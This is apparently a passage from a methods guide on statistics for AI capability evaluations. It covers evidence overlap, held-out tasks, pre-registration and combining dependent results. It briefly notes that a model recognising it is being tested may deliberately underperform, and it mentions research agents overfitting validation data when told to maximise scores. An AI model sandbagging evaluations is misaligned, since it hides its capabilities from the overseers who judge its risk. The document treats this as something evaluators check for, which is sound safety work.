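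A register should record which version of the suite produced each figure, particularly because METR keeps revising its work. In November 2026, METR published a new round of capability evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

### Findings quoted back

One result can also look like several when other sources repeat it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data about AI, takes the figures on its *METR Time Horizons* page directly from METR, so a report that cites both organisations has one source. Checking the original source can correct the description of a result too. Epoch's introduction says that a model's figure depends on "the longest task that the model can complete", whereas METR fits a curve to the results and finds the task length at which the predicted success rate is 50%.

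Forecasts can also repeat earlier results, though less obviously. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, observes that other famous charts of rapid AI progress often use METR's concept and data. He also thinks that METR's tasks are much tidier than real work and so overestimate what AI can do. Forecasts built on those data would share any such error, so their agreement with METR's chart is not a reason to dismiss his criticism.

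Circular citation is the hardest case to spot. For example, an outside evaluator reports to a developer that a model "approaches expert level" in virology, and the developer quotes this in its system card. A year later, the evaluator publishes a survey of the field that cites the system card as evidence that developers are seeing expert-level performance. The developer's next risk report then cites the survey. Four documents now contain the finding, and the later three each cite a respectable source, but only the evaluator's original test produced any data. Writing the date of each document beside its citation usually reveals the circle, because the citations all lead back to the earliest document.

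### Measuring the overlap

In a hypothetical example, a developer claims that its new model does not cross the biology threshold. It offers four lines of evidence: internal testing, a comparison with human experts, an outside review, and a comparison with the previous model. The reviewer finds that these rely on ten sets of results. An X means that the line of evidence relies on that set.

| Set of results | Produced by | Status for the claim | Internal testing | Experts | Outside review | Previous model |
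|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model on protocol questions | Developer | Exploratory | X | X | X | X |
| New model on virology questions | Developer | Confirmatory | X | X | X | X |
| New model on gene-sequence questions | Developer | Confirmatory | X | | X | X |
| New model in a trial with novices | Developer | Confirmatory | X | | X | X |
| Informal probing by staff | Developer | Exploratory | X | | | |
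| Experts on protocol questions | Benchmark's authors | Exploratory | | X | X | |
| Experts on virology questions | Benchmark's authors | Exploratory | | X | X | |
| Outside team's attempts to get harmful help | Outside team | Confirmatory | | | X | |
| Previous model on all three question sets | Developer | Exploratory | | | | X |
| Previous model in a trial with novices | Developer | Exploratory | | | | X |

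The outside review relies on seven sets of results, only one of which the outside team produced. Those seven include every set that the comparison with experts uses. Only four of the ten sets are confirmatory.

Medical researchers summarise this kind of table with a measure called the corrected covered area, or CCA. It comes from Pieper, Antoine and colleagues (2014), in *Systematic review finds overlapping reviews were not mentioned in every other overview*. The formula is

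CCA = (N − r) / (rc − r)

where r is the number of distinct sources (the rows), c is the number of lines of evidence (the columns that can hold an X), and N is the number of Xs. The first X in each row is not a repeat, so the table contains N − r repeats. It has rc cells, so the largest possible number of repeats is rc − r. The CCA is the share of possible repeats that actually occur. It is 0 if the lines have no sources in common and 1 if every line uses every source.

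The example has r = 10, c = 4 and N = 22, which gives

CCA = (22 − 10) / (40 − 10) = 12/30 = 0.40

The correction is to subtract r. Without this step, the ratio would be N/rc, which *Effectiveness of lasers in managing dentine hypersensitivity* calls the covered area, and four lines with nothing in common would score 0.25 rather than 0.

Overlap between lines of evidence is an error only when someone adds them together to support one conclusion. *Personalized PET Imaging in Gastric Cancer*, a medical overview, did not pool its studies again, so it treats the CCA as a measure of redundancy rather than of double-counting. The developer may use the protocol score in all four lines, as long as it does not write that "four independent lines of evidence" agree. It may also reuse the score for a separate claim, such as that the model is a useful laboratory assistant.

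A single figure for the whole table does not show which lines overlap, so the reviewer should also calculate the CCA for each pair. For two lines, the CCA is the number of shared sources divided by the number of distinct sources across both. It is 4/7, or 57%, for the outside review and the comparison with experts, and 2/8, or 25%, for the comparison with experts and the comparison with the previous model. If each task is a row, the old and new versions of METR's suite share 155 of 243 tasks, a CCA of 64%.

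### Reading the number

Medical researchers usually call a CCA of up to 5% slight, 6–10% moderate, 11–15% high, and anything above 15% very high, so the example's 40% is very high. But *Impact of matrix-construction assumptions on quantitative overlap assessment in overviews* (Bracchiglione, Meza and colleagues, 2025) describes these cut-offs as arbitrary and reports that nobody has tested how well they predict biased conclusions. The cut-offs suit AI registers even less, because those will often be small. In a table with ten sources and four lines, two repeats are enough for "moderate" and five for "very high".

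The figure also depends on how someone builds the table. Bracchiglione and colleagues built 16 tables for each of seven medical overviews, varying choices such as whether to merge several publications from one study. The difference between an overview's lowest and highest CCA ranged from 1.2 to 13.5 percentage points. The largest difference could move an overview from "slight" to "very high" overlap.

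One of these choices is whether to count cells that could never have held a mark. *Procalcitonin in Medullary Thyroid Carcinoma* repeated its calculation without the cells for studies published after a review had finished its search. In the biology example, suppose the outside team made its own attempts to get harmful help after the developer had completed the other three lines of evidence. Those three lines could not have used the team's results, and removing the corresponding three cells changes the CCA to 12/27, or 44%.

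Another choice is how finely to divide a source. *Aldehyde dehydrogenase 2 rs671 polymorphism and multiple diseases* cautions that a CCA can overstate the overlap when two reviews take different data from the same study. For example, ten evaluations appear 30 times across Artificial Analysis's six profession indexes, so the CCA is (30 − 10)/(60 − 10), which is again 0.40. But the company describes AA-Omniscience differently for each index, with statutes in the Legal Index and pharmacology in the healthcare one. If every index used its own questions, AA-Omniscience would count as six sources, and the CCA would fall to (30 − 15)/(90 − 15), or 0.20. Whoever publishes the figure should say how they counted sources.

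A low CCA can also hide an important overlap, because every row counts equally. RE-Bench and METR's original suite have a pairwise CCA of 7/170, or 4%, which is slight on the usual scale, even though the shared tasks made up half of the long tasks. CCA does not detect a shared grader if the rows list only sets of results. It works best as a quick way to find the parts of a report that need closer reading.

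### Lessons from medical meta-analysis

Medicine has had these tools for years, but authors still neglect them. Bracchiglione and colleagues examined 193 overviews from early 2023 and found that 44% did not mention overlap at all. Senn concluded from the errors he had collected that readers cannot rely on the authors or the journal, and that papers should publish enough for others to check the result. He criticised a popular quality checklist because six of its ten questions concern finding and selecting studies, while double-counting could at most come under a general question about whether the authors combined findings appropriately. He also gave an example of "spurious precision" in animal research, in which the analysts treated rat pups from the same litter as independent, although there were far fewer mothers than pups.

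AI evaluators can double-count evidence by treating repeated attempts at one task as separate tasks. METR reports that on tasks of about two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR would therefore have learned little from further attempts at most of those tasks. To account for this, Kwa and colleagues calculate confidence intervals by resampling groups of related tasks, then tasks, then attempts.

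A reader can sometimes detect double-counting from the published figures. Senn describes how the statistician Peter Lee showed that a study of passive smoking had too few participants for the precision it claimed. The same reasoning applies to AI evaluations. Suppose a model solves 31 of 50 tasks. If each task is a single pass or fail, the standard error, which measures the likely size of chance variation in the score, is about 7 percentage points. If the report gives 2 points instead, the evaluators may have run each task about 12 times and counted the roughly 600 attempts as independent results. The smaller figure could be right for those 50 tasks, but it would be too small for a claim about biology tasks in general.

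Senn's last recommendation was to make correction normal. He had told the Cochrane Collaboration, which publishes medical reviews, that one of its reviews counted patients twice, and more than two years later it had not corrected the review. A register at least makes corrections easier to carry through. If the developer in the biology example finds a faulty answer key for its protocol questions, the first row of the table shows that all four lines of evidence need revising.

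## Testing a risk hypothesis on results that did not suggest it

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 20 subtests of 50 tasks each. She drew each subtest from a large pool of similar tasks, and the model's true success rate in every pool is 30%, so no subtest deserves special attention. The model has only about an 8% chance of reaching 40% on any one subtest, but with 20 subtests it has about an 83% chance of reaching 40% on at least one, and its highest subtest score will average about 42%. If her team treats 40% as alarming, most harmless models will reach that threshold on at least one subtest.

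Suppose the best score is 21 out of 50, on a subtest about flaws in network software. If the evaluator reruns those 50 tasks, the new score will tend to appear to confirm the alarm. The model did well largely because the subtest happened to include many tasks it can solve, and those tasks are still in the rerun. On 50 new tasks of the same kind, the expected score is back at 30%.

### Why rerunning the same tasks is not enough

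*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of chance variation in a score. Prediction noise arises because a model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next. Data noise arises because the evaluator could have drawn a different, equally good set of questions. Running the model more times on the same questions averages out prediction noise but does not reduce data noise.

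Let p be the model's chance of solving a given task, which differs from task to task. The variance of a single result is then

total variance = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p

where the first term is prediction noise and the second is data noise.

For example, suppose the model always solves 20% of the tasks in the network pool, solves another 20% half the time, and never solves the remaining 60%. Its overall success rate is 30%. The prediction noise is 0.05 and the data noise is 0.16, so data noise makes up about 76% of the total. When the evaluator reruns the 50 tasks, she can expect the model to keep about 76% of the 12 points it gained by luck and score about 39%. Averaging a hundred reruns would estimate this score more precisely, but it would still be about 9 points above the model's success rate on network tasks in general. A single rerun has about an even chance of reaching 40%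 again, compared with an 8% chance for 50 new tasks.

Rerunning the same tasks is enough when a claim concerns only those tasks. If each of the 50 tasks tested a known flaw in one company's network, the evaluator would only need to know how reliably the model exploits those flaws. Most claims about risk extend beyond the tasks tested.

### Where fresh results can come from

An evaluator has four main ways to get results that did not suggest her hypothesis.

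| Source | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks set aside before the first run | Fewer tasks for each purpose | The two halves may share material |
| New tasks written after the alarm | Experts' time | They may be harder or easier than the old ones |
| Private tasks held by a third party | Arranging access | Readers cannot inspect them |
| A later model | Waiting for its release | The result concerns a different model |

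Setting tasks aside takes little effort, but the evaluator has to do it before she sees any scores. She should also keep tasks that share a source on the same side of the split, because two questions about the same laboratory protocol partly test the same thing. *Routing Beyond Task Categories* (2026) did this with 180 questions from LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark. It took 60 questions from each of three subsets, using 20 for development and holding out 40. The questions were selected by a fixed rule, and in two of the subsets all questions with the same recorded source stayed on the same side.

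The remaining subset, SeqQA, has 15 subtasks, all of which appeared among the development questions. The paper therefore describes its evaluation as a test of new questions within familiar subtasks, which cannot show whether performance would transfer to an unseen biological capability. It adds that its checks could not catch every paraphrase or conceptual link. New questions of a familiar kind are the right test of whether a model can attack network software, but the evaluator should hold out whole families to test a claim about hacking in general.

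Splitting the tasks also makes each estimate less precise. With a true success rate of 30%, the standard error is about 6.5 percentage points on 50 tasks and 9.2 points on 25. Evaluators usually have to make the split themselves. Of the benchmarks reviewed in *Measuring what Matters* (2025), 275 had only a test set, while 164 also had training or validation data.

New tasks can differ in difficulty from the old ones, however carefully the evaluator writes them. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) built new test sets for two image-recognition benchmarks by closely following the original procedures. Accuracy dropped by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and by 11–14% on ImageNet. The paper attributes the drops to slightly harder images rather than to years of work that fitted classifiers to the old images. Each percentage point that a classifier had gained on the old images went with a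 gain of more than one point on the new ones. The newest classifiers also lost the least, although they had had the most opportunity to adapt to the old test.

If a model scores 42% on the original tasks and 33% on new ones, the new tasks may be harder, or the first score may have been partly luck. The evaluator can check by giving both sets to an older model whose results did not help form the hypothesis. If that model's score also drops by about 9 points, the new tasks are probably harder. If its score stays about the same, the first result was probably partly luck. A better method is to write 100 tasks at the start and hold back a random half for the later test, which rules out any systematic difference in difficulty.

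A third party can keep tasks out of the developer's reach. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, describe a common arrangement in machine learning in which an organiser publishes data for development but keeps the test answers secret. Public tests lack this protection. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) reports that a deliberate "cheating model" scored over 96% on the medical questions (MedQA) in HELM Lite, a public suite of language-model tests. The best model on the official leaderboard, GPT-4o, scored 86.3%.

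### Tuning on some tasks and scoring on others

Good elicitation helps evaluators avoid underestimating what a model can do, as the UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* explains. But keeping the best of many prompts can inflate the score. If an evaluator tries 20 equally good prompts on the same 50 tasks from the network pool, the best prompt will score about 36% on average, although its expected score on new tasks is still 30%.

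METR's evaluation protocol (2024) avoids this by dividing the tasks into two sets. The evaluator improves her prompts and tools on the development tasks, as many times as she likes, and then runs the model on the test tasks. NAAIMES (2026), a network that issues guidance for outside evaluators, also treats elicitation experiments as a separate part of an evaluation.

Some of the model's failures in the final test may have nothing to do with its ability, such as those caused by a tool crashing. METR calls these failures spurious and lets the evaluator repair them even at that stage, either by fixing the problem and rerunning the task or by counting the run as a success. She should work on real failures during development and leave any that appear in the final test uncorrected. For failures that involve a tradeoff, METR permits either treatment. This gives her some freedom after she has seen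 the results. Repairing five runs out of 50 can add 10 percentage points, almost the whole gap between 30% and the alarming 42%, so she should write down beforehand which kinds of failure she will repair.

Tuning on the test set may do little damage in some cases. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 small models to compare two ways of choosing hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that researchers choose before training. One way used separate validation data, and the other used the test data. Tuning on the test data raised scores significantly on all five benchmarks. But on CIFAR-10 the two methods gave the same score in 48% of comparisons, nearly always because both led to the same settings. The average gain was smaller than run-to-run variation in 20 of the 24 pairings of model type and benchmark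 in the main results, and rankings barely changed.

This is only limited reassurance for capability evaluators. The largest of these models had 142 million parameters, and the datasets contained thousands of examples, while a capability test may have 50 tasks. Stable rankings also don't help determine whether one model's score crosses a fixed threshold.

A held-out score can also be too low for the claim it supports, because a real attacker may tune prompts too. If the concern is an attacker who can make 20 attempts and recognise a success, the evaluator should count a held-out task as solved when any of 20 attempts succeeds. By that measure, the model's true success rate in the network pool is 40%, because 20 attempts are almost certain to solve any task that the model solves half the time. This result applies to a more capable attacker, so the evaluator should decide which attacker she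 means before she sees the scores.

### How a held-out set wears out

Once an evaluator has seen a score on held-out tasks, it can influence what she tries next, so the same tasks no longer provide an independent test. Hofman and colleagues describe a researcher who gets a disappointing test result, adjusts the model to reduce overfitting, and tests again on the same data. The second score is probably higher, but it is not an unbiased estimate. They argue that researchers should use a test set only once.

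*Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026), a study of AI agents that answer business questions from databases, followed this rule strictly. It ran each system once on its 80 test tasks and then declared the set "spent". The team had used another 80 tasks repeatedly during development, so the paper calls the scores on them optimistic and reports them only beside the test scores. If the two differ, the paper treats the test score as the result.

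Using each held-out set only once requires a lot of data, so statisticians have looked for ways to reuse them. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) introduced the reusable holdout. An analyst may explore her main dataset freely, but she can reach the held-out data only through an algorithm that checks her hypotheses against it. This protects the held-out data because everything she learns from it could be written in a short description. However, according to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the number of bad hypotheses the method can handle grows only with the square of the size of the held-out set.

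Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, give a formula for a simple version of this idea. An AI agent submits a series of models and learns only whether each one beat the best so far. Let n be the number of test examples, N the number of different sequences of answers that the agent could have received by a given improvement, and δ the probability of error that the researchers accept at that point. The measured error rate should then be within

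√( ln(2N/δ) / (2n) )

of the true one. With 5,000 examples and up to 50 submissions, the margin is about 2.4 percentage points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh. With only 200 tasks, the same formula gives margins of about 12 and 23 points. A capability evaluator with a small private set can therefore get very little from the guarantee, and the one-use rule is safer.

These guarantees cover the worst case. In practice, many heavily reused benchmarks have held up well, as the ImageNet replication found. To find out why, Bertran and colleagues studied AI research agents that developed models by trial and error. They compressed each agent's successful strategy into a short prompt and gave it to a new agent, which had the training data but no access to the validation data. With prompts of 32 tokens, roughly two dozen words, the new agents largely matched the originals. The winning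 strategies were mostly familiar choices that could be described in a few words, so they could contain little information about quirks of the validation data.

The agents behaved differently when the researchers gave them the validation data itself and told them to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the score on the validation data was more than 10% better than on unseen data. Those gains disappeared when new agents worked from short prompts. An evaluation team could apply this check to a development set it has used heavily. One member would describe the elicitation method in a short paragraph, and a colleague who has never seen the tasks would rebuild it from that description. If the rebuilt version scored much lower, the original probably depended on details of those tasks.

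Reporting many separate scores can make a benchmark unreliable after fewer submissions. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, asked how large a test set must be to track the best model as developers respond to earlier results. The size need only grow with the logarithm of the number of submissions if there is one overall score, but it may have to grow with the square root if users can weight many separate criteria as they like. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 doubles the logarithm but multiplies the square root by ten.

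They also attacked four public language-model benchmarks to see what this could mean in practice. The attack generated thousands of random "routers", each of which sends every question to one of two real models, and combined the routers that appeared to do well into a final one by majority vote. In one version, the attacker saw a router's score on each task unless an earlier entry had scored at least as high on every task. The final router ranked first on the reused questions in 95% of trials, averaged over the benchmarks. When the attacker saw an overall score only if it set a new record, the figure was 49%. The final router never ranked first on the held-out questions.

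Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary model development causes this kind of damage, because their attacks made up to 32,768 submissions. Their result still gives evaluators a reason to limit the detail they share with developers. A third party that holds private tasks can tell the developer only whether the model passed and withhold subtest scores. It can also log every run and who saw the result, so that later readers can judge whether the task set was still fresh. *Learning When to Withdraw* (2026), a study of fine-tuned language-model agents, makes the kind of disclosure needed. It held out whole families of scenarios but cautions readers against treating them as an untouched final test, because its training scenarios and scoring method had developed alongside earlier evaluations.

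### What a pre-registration must fix

A pre-registration is a dated record of the hypothesis, the method and how the evaluator will interpret each outcome, made before the results exist so that readers can see which decisions came first. Psychologists adopted the practice after large projects failed to reproduce many published findings. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* cites a 2015 project in which 97% of the original studies had reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the repeat studies did. Pre-registered studies now tend to report smaller effects and more null results. This suggests that the practice reduces bias, although researchers who choose to pre-register may also be more careful in other ways.

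AI researchers' choices of method can reverse a finding. The same paper simulated 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it. It varied the models, prompts, questions and handling of outliers, among other things. Some versions showed strong anchoring, and others showed a strong effect in the opposite direction. Changing only the measure can also greatly affect a result. Hofman and colleagues describe a study that predicted how widely social media posts would spread. Its predictions of whether a post would get at least ten re-posts were nearly 100% accurate, but its predictions of the exact number explained only about 35% of the variation.

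Hofman and colleagues propose registering in two stages, before a researcher trains any models and again before the final test. This suits capability evaluation well. Before she begins elicitation, the evaluator records:

- the risk hypothesis, its rivals, and how probable she thinks each one is;
- the development tasks and held-out tasks, with version numbers, and who has seen them;
- the exact model version she will test;
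- the measure of success, and how many separate hypotheses she will test;
- what she has already tried, including any results that suggested the hypothesis.

After elicitation, but before anyone runs the held-out tasks, she adds the exact prompts and tools, the number of attempts, the grader and its instructions, and the rules for failed or unreadable runs. She also commits to reading each possible outcome in a certain way. Suppose the rival hypotheses are that the model solves 50% of network tasks or only 30%, and she gives the first a probability of 10%. For 50 new tasks, she could register this table:

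| Tasks solved | Likelihood ratio for 50% over 30% | Probability of the 50% hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1/61 | 0.2% |
| 18 | 1/5 | 2% |
| 20 | 1.1 | 11% |
| 22 | 6 | 41% |
| 25 | 78 | 90% |

A score of 20 out of 50 reaches the team's alarm line of 40%, but it hardly changes the probability of either hypothesis because it is almost equally likely under both. Without the table, a worried team might well have treated that score as confirmation. Reaching 40% is also weaker evidence when more hypotheses are tested. Retesting the three highest subtests instead of one would give a model with a true rate of 30% about a 23% chance of reaching 40% on at least one of them.

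A plan can allow for changes if it states the conditions in advance. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* gives the example of switching to harder items from a backup set if pilot accuracy is above 90%. Evaluators can also depart from the plan, as long as they say so and explain why.

*PREP-Eval v1.0* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) notes that AI evaluation has no established protocol and proposes one for pre-registering and reporting evaluations. The STREAM reporting standard also has a criterion on pre-registration.

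*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* argues that cheap experiments make selective reporting worse, because a researcher can search through many versions and report one. This is its reply to a quoted objection that the benefit of pre-registration is hard to see "when it costs $1 and 30 seconds to run an experiment". Publishing the code does not solve the problem, since others can repeat the final version without learning about the rest.

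A more serious worry is that a researcher can look at the results before registering. Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023) present the argument as a dialogue in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*. One speaker suggests registering before anyone collects the data. The other replies that this would allow only one pre-registered study per dataset, and most papers on language processing reuse old datasets. The first speaker welcomes this because it would encourage researchers to build new tests.

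Søgaard and colleagues also point out that clinical trials have an obvious deadline for registration, when the first patient is assigned to a treatment, but language research does not. For a capability evaluation on held-out tasks, the deadline is the model's first run on them. If a third party holds the tasks, it can use its log to confirm that the registration came before that run.

### Registering before the next model exists

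Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a protocol that makes it impossible for researchers who label data with language models to see their final results early. Such a researcher can p-hack by changing the prompt or settings until the labels support the conclusion she wants. Under the protocol, she settles her method using current models, registers it with a rule for which future models are eligible, and runs the analysis on the first eligible model released.

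The researchers tested the idea on two questions with known answers. In one, models judged whether AI had written each of 100 scientific peer reviews from 2020. Language models were not yet widely available then, so the right answer was always no. In the other, models read people's food diaries for 100 pairs of consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. No one had tried to change the participants' diets, so the second day should have been lower about half the time. The researchers tried 11 configurations of prompts and settings on 20 models. They counted a configuration as manipulated if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or picked the second day at least 53% of the time.

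| Test | Manipulated results with a next model to check | Failed to carry over to the next model |
|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 (73.9%) |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 (72.7%) |
| Pre-registered test, both questions | 7 | 6 (85.7%) |

The team pre-registered its test on 25 March 2026, six days before the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out. Seven results are too few to establish a rate, since a standard 95% interval for 6 out of 7 is about 49% to 97%.

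The food-diary figure is also weaker evidence than it looks. With 100 pairs, a result must reach 59% to be statistically significant, but the team counted 53% as manipulation. A model choosing at random would reach 53% about 31% of the time, so 69% of apparent manipulations would fail to recur on a second run, close to the observed 72.7%. The comparison is rough because the models did not choose at random and all read the same diaries. But many of the failures to carry over may have been due to chance, as with the network subtest, rather than to a difference between models, and registration protects against both.

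Thomas and colleagues checked whether their protocol would also suppress real effects. They resampled the diaries to create true differences of known size, and found that the next model detected these about as often as a repeat measurement with the same model did. The protocol adds little delay, as the median wait for the next release in their study was about ten days. Waiting without registering would not be enough, because at least one configuration still produced a manipulated result on four of the six models released after the registration.

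These experiments use models to measure the reviews or the diaries, and a different model can measure them equally well. But a capability report is usually about one particular model, so testing that model's successor is not a substitute. If the next model scores 30% on network tasks, the developer still doesn't know whether the current one can break into networks. To find out, the developer needs to test the current model on fresh tasks.

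The protocol does apply to the parts of a capability evaluation that use a model as an instrument. An evaluator who relies on an automated grader could register a plan to re-grade the same answers with the first eligible grader released afterwards. This would help show whether a high score depended on how one particular grader marks, although it would not reduce the data noise in the tasks. Evaluators can also use a later model to test a general claim, for example that a certain set of tools improves performance on hacking tasks.

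### Acting before the retest

Writing 50 new tasks takes time, and a developer that has seen signs of a dangerous capability may have to decide about a release before the tasks are ready. An unconfirmed result can justify a precaution. If the possible harm is 20 times as great as the burden of temporary safeguards that would prevent it, the safeguards are worthwhile at any probability above 5%. Suppose a team puts the probability of a dangerous capability at 4%, and an exploratory result with a likelihood ratio of 2 raises it to about 8%. The team should add the safeguards, even though it still thinks the model is probably harmless. Several companies reasoned similarly about biological weapons in 2025.

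The report should state this reasoning openly. It could say, "One of 20 subtests gave a high score. We have not yet tested whether this result holds on new tasks, and we are restricting access until we have." *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* similarly allows researchers to report unexpected findings freely if they label them as exploratory. Those findings become much more credible if a pre-registered study later confirms them.

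Safeguards imposed after an alarm need a planned retest, because the twenty-subtest search would flag 83% of harmless models. If the safeguards were permanent, most harmless models would be restricted along with the dangerous ones, and the search would hardly help to tell them apart. When the developer imposes safeguards, it should therefore set a date for the new test and register which results would lead it to keep or remove them. Until then, repeating the old tasks should not count as confirming the risk or clearing the model, whatever the score.

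The precaution can itself lead to double-counting. A later report may say that the developer "treated the model as crossing the threshold" and cite this alongside the original score. The developer made that decision because of the score, so the two are one piece of evidence.

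## Weighing results that overlap

An evaluator who has finished her retest may have five results that support the same conclusion. Her register shows that no two of them contain the same runs, but three share an automated grader and all five used the same prompts. Together they deserve less weight than five independent findings, but probably more than a single finding.

### Dependence once the hypothesis is fixed

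For weighing evidence, two results are dependent if their errors are still correlated once we know whether the hypothesis is true. A correlation between two benchmarks' scores does not show this by itself. Across a hundred models, chemistry and biology scores will rise and fall together because some models are much more capable than others, even if the two tests have different authors, tasks and graders. To check for dependence, evaluators can compare models of equal ability. If the models that score higher than expected on one test also do so on the other, the tests share a source of error.

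Results can also be dependent when a hypothesis covers several levels of ability. In the earlier six-of-ten example, which gave a likelihood ratio of about 11, a model below the threshold had a true success rate of 0.1 or 0.3. Suppose the model then solves six of ten entirely new tasks. Multiplying 11 by 11 would still be wrong, even though chance affects the two sets separately. The first result nearly ruled out a rate of 0.1, so if the model is below the threshold, its rate is almost certainly 0.3, which makes another six successes less surprising. The second result therefore has a ratio of only about 5.5. The combined ratio is about 61, not 121, so it raises a prior of 10% to 87% rather than 93%.

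### Where shared errors come from

Tests can share tasks, a grader, elicitation methods or leaked questions, and a model that recognises when it is being tested can deliberately underperform on all the tests. Leaks can affect even two benchmarks with no questions in common if both draw on the same published exercises.

When several low scores agree, the evaluator should first check for weak elicitation and for signs that the model recognized it was being tested, because either can lower all the scores at once. If the scores are high instead, she should check for leaked questions and lenient grading.

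Replacing one AI grader with another company's may help less than expected. Shao and colleagues cite research showing that larger and more accurate models make highly correlated errors even when their designs and developers differ. A better check is to have human experts regrade a sample of answers from each test and see whether the automated grader made the same kind of mistake on both tests.

### The effective number of results

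The effective number of results is the number of independent results that would carry as much information as a set of dependent ones. Clemen and Winkler published a formula for it in 1985, which Shao and colleagues use as a point of comparison. It applies to k results whose errors follow a normal distribution with the same variance σ², where every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

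(σ²/k) × [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

An average of n independent results would have a variance of σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives

n = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

With five results and a correlation of 0.6, the effective number is 5/3.4, or about 1.5.

The same correction applies to likelihood ratios if each hypothesis predicts a single average score. The evaluator multiplies the separate ratios and raises the product to the power 1/[1 + (k − 1)ρ]. If five results each have a ratio of 2 and ρ is 0.6, the product is 32, and raising it to the power 1/3.4 gives about 2.8. The table gives results for other correlations, starting from a prior of 10%.

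| Correlation ρ | Effective number | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability of the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 32 | 78% |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 6.9 | 43% |
| 0.4 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 30% |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 2.8 | 24% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 20% |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 18% |

The ratio falls most at low correlations. Raising ρ from 0 to 0.2 cuts the ratio from 32 to 6.9, whereas raising ρ from 0.6 to 1 only cuts it from 2.8 to 2. An evaluator who is confident only that ρ lies between 0.4 and 0.8 can use the table to report a probability between 20% and 30%. She can estimate ρ roughly by running the tests on several older models whose abilities are well established, and checking whether the models that score unexpectedly well or badly on one test do the same on the others.

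Adding more results cannot raise the effective number above 1/ρ, which is about 1.7 when ρ is 0.6. A sixth test of the same kind would raise it only from 1.47 to 1.5. A sixth test with a ratio of 2 and independent errors would double the combined ratio, from 2.8 to 5.5. Money is therefore usually better spent on a different kind of evidence than on more tests of the same kind.

Whether it is cautious to assume a high correlation depends on whether the results are reassuring or alarming. Suppose all five results are reassuring, each with a likelihood ratio of 1/2. The probability of danger falls from 10% to about 0.3% if they are independent, but only to 5.3% if they are fully dependent. A developer arguing that a model is safe should therefore report the probability at a high ρ. When the results are alarming, a high ρ gives the lowest estimate of the risk, so a developer who always used it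 could dismiss a real warning.

### Ways to combine dependent results

The formula is a convenient summary, but real results rarely have equal correlations and normal errors. Evaluators can use several other methods, depending on what they know about the overlap.

| Method | When it fits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| One joint model of all results | The evaluator can describe the shared cause | The answer depends on estimates she may have to guess |
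| Standard errors clustered by task family | One test contains many related tasks | It misses a fault that affects every family |
| One result per source | The results are copies or nearly so | It discards information when dependence is partial |
| Covariance intersection | Nobody knows the correlation | It gains little if all the tests measure one thing |

A joint model calculates the probability of all the results together under each hypothesis. For example, a model above the threshold passes each of two biology tests 80% of the time, and a model below it passes each 20% of the time. Each pass has a ratio of 4, so two independent passes would give 16. But both tests use the same grader, and the evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that it is lenient enough to pass any model. For the overall pass rates to be 80% and 20%, the rates with a sound grader must be 7/9 and 1/9. The probability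 of passing both tests is then

above threshold: 0.1 + 0.9 × (7/9)² = 0.644

below threshold: 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)² = 0.111

The combined ratio is 5.8, much closer to 4 than to 16. If experts regrade some answers and confirm that the grader is sound, each pass has a ratio of 7 and the two together give 49. Adding a third test with the same unchecked grader would be much less useful, and a pass would even lower the combined ratio to about 5.2. A model above the threshold would pass all three tests only 47% of the time with a sound grader but always with a lenient one, so a perfect record makes leniency more likely. The effective-number formula cannot produce this drop because it assumes that errors vary smoothly, whereas the grader here either works or fails completely.

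Clustered standard errors account for related tasks within one test. If a test contains families of m similar tasks, and results within a family have correlation ρ, the variance of the score grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, called the design effect. Suppose the 50 tasks on which a model scored 62% consist of ten families of five, with a correlation of 0.5. The design effect is 3, so the standard error rises from about 7 percentage points to 12, and the 50 tasks provide as much information as about 17 independent ones.

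The correction can be larger than this. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for comparing evaluations, cites Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) as showing that clustered standard errors can be more than three times the usual ones. If the standard error triples, 900 results provide only as much information as 100 independent ones.

Evaluators also have to decide what counts as one trial. Kaur discusses the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reported harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in all, but did not report how many of those were harmful, so readers could work out a rate per prompt but not per response. Anthropic did note that one of the four prompts had caused trouble in about half of its responses, which means the responses were not independent. Kaur makes a similar point about an expert who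 tries a hundred attacks on a model, basing each on the last. The expert has run one trial, and repeating it means starting again with a different person or random seed and no shared information.

For unknown correlations, engineers who merge sensor readings use covariance intersection, which Julier and Uhlmann introduced in 1997. To combine two estimates with variances V₁ and V₂, they choose a weight w between 0 and 1 and calculate the combined variance V from

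1/V = w/V₁ + (1 − w)/V₂

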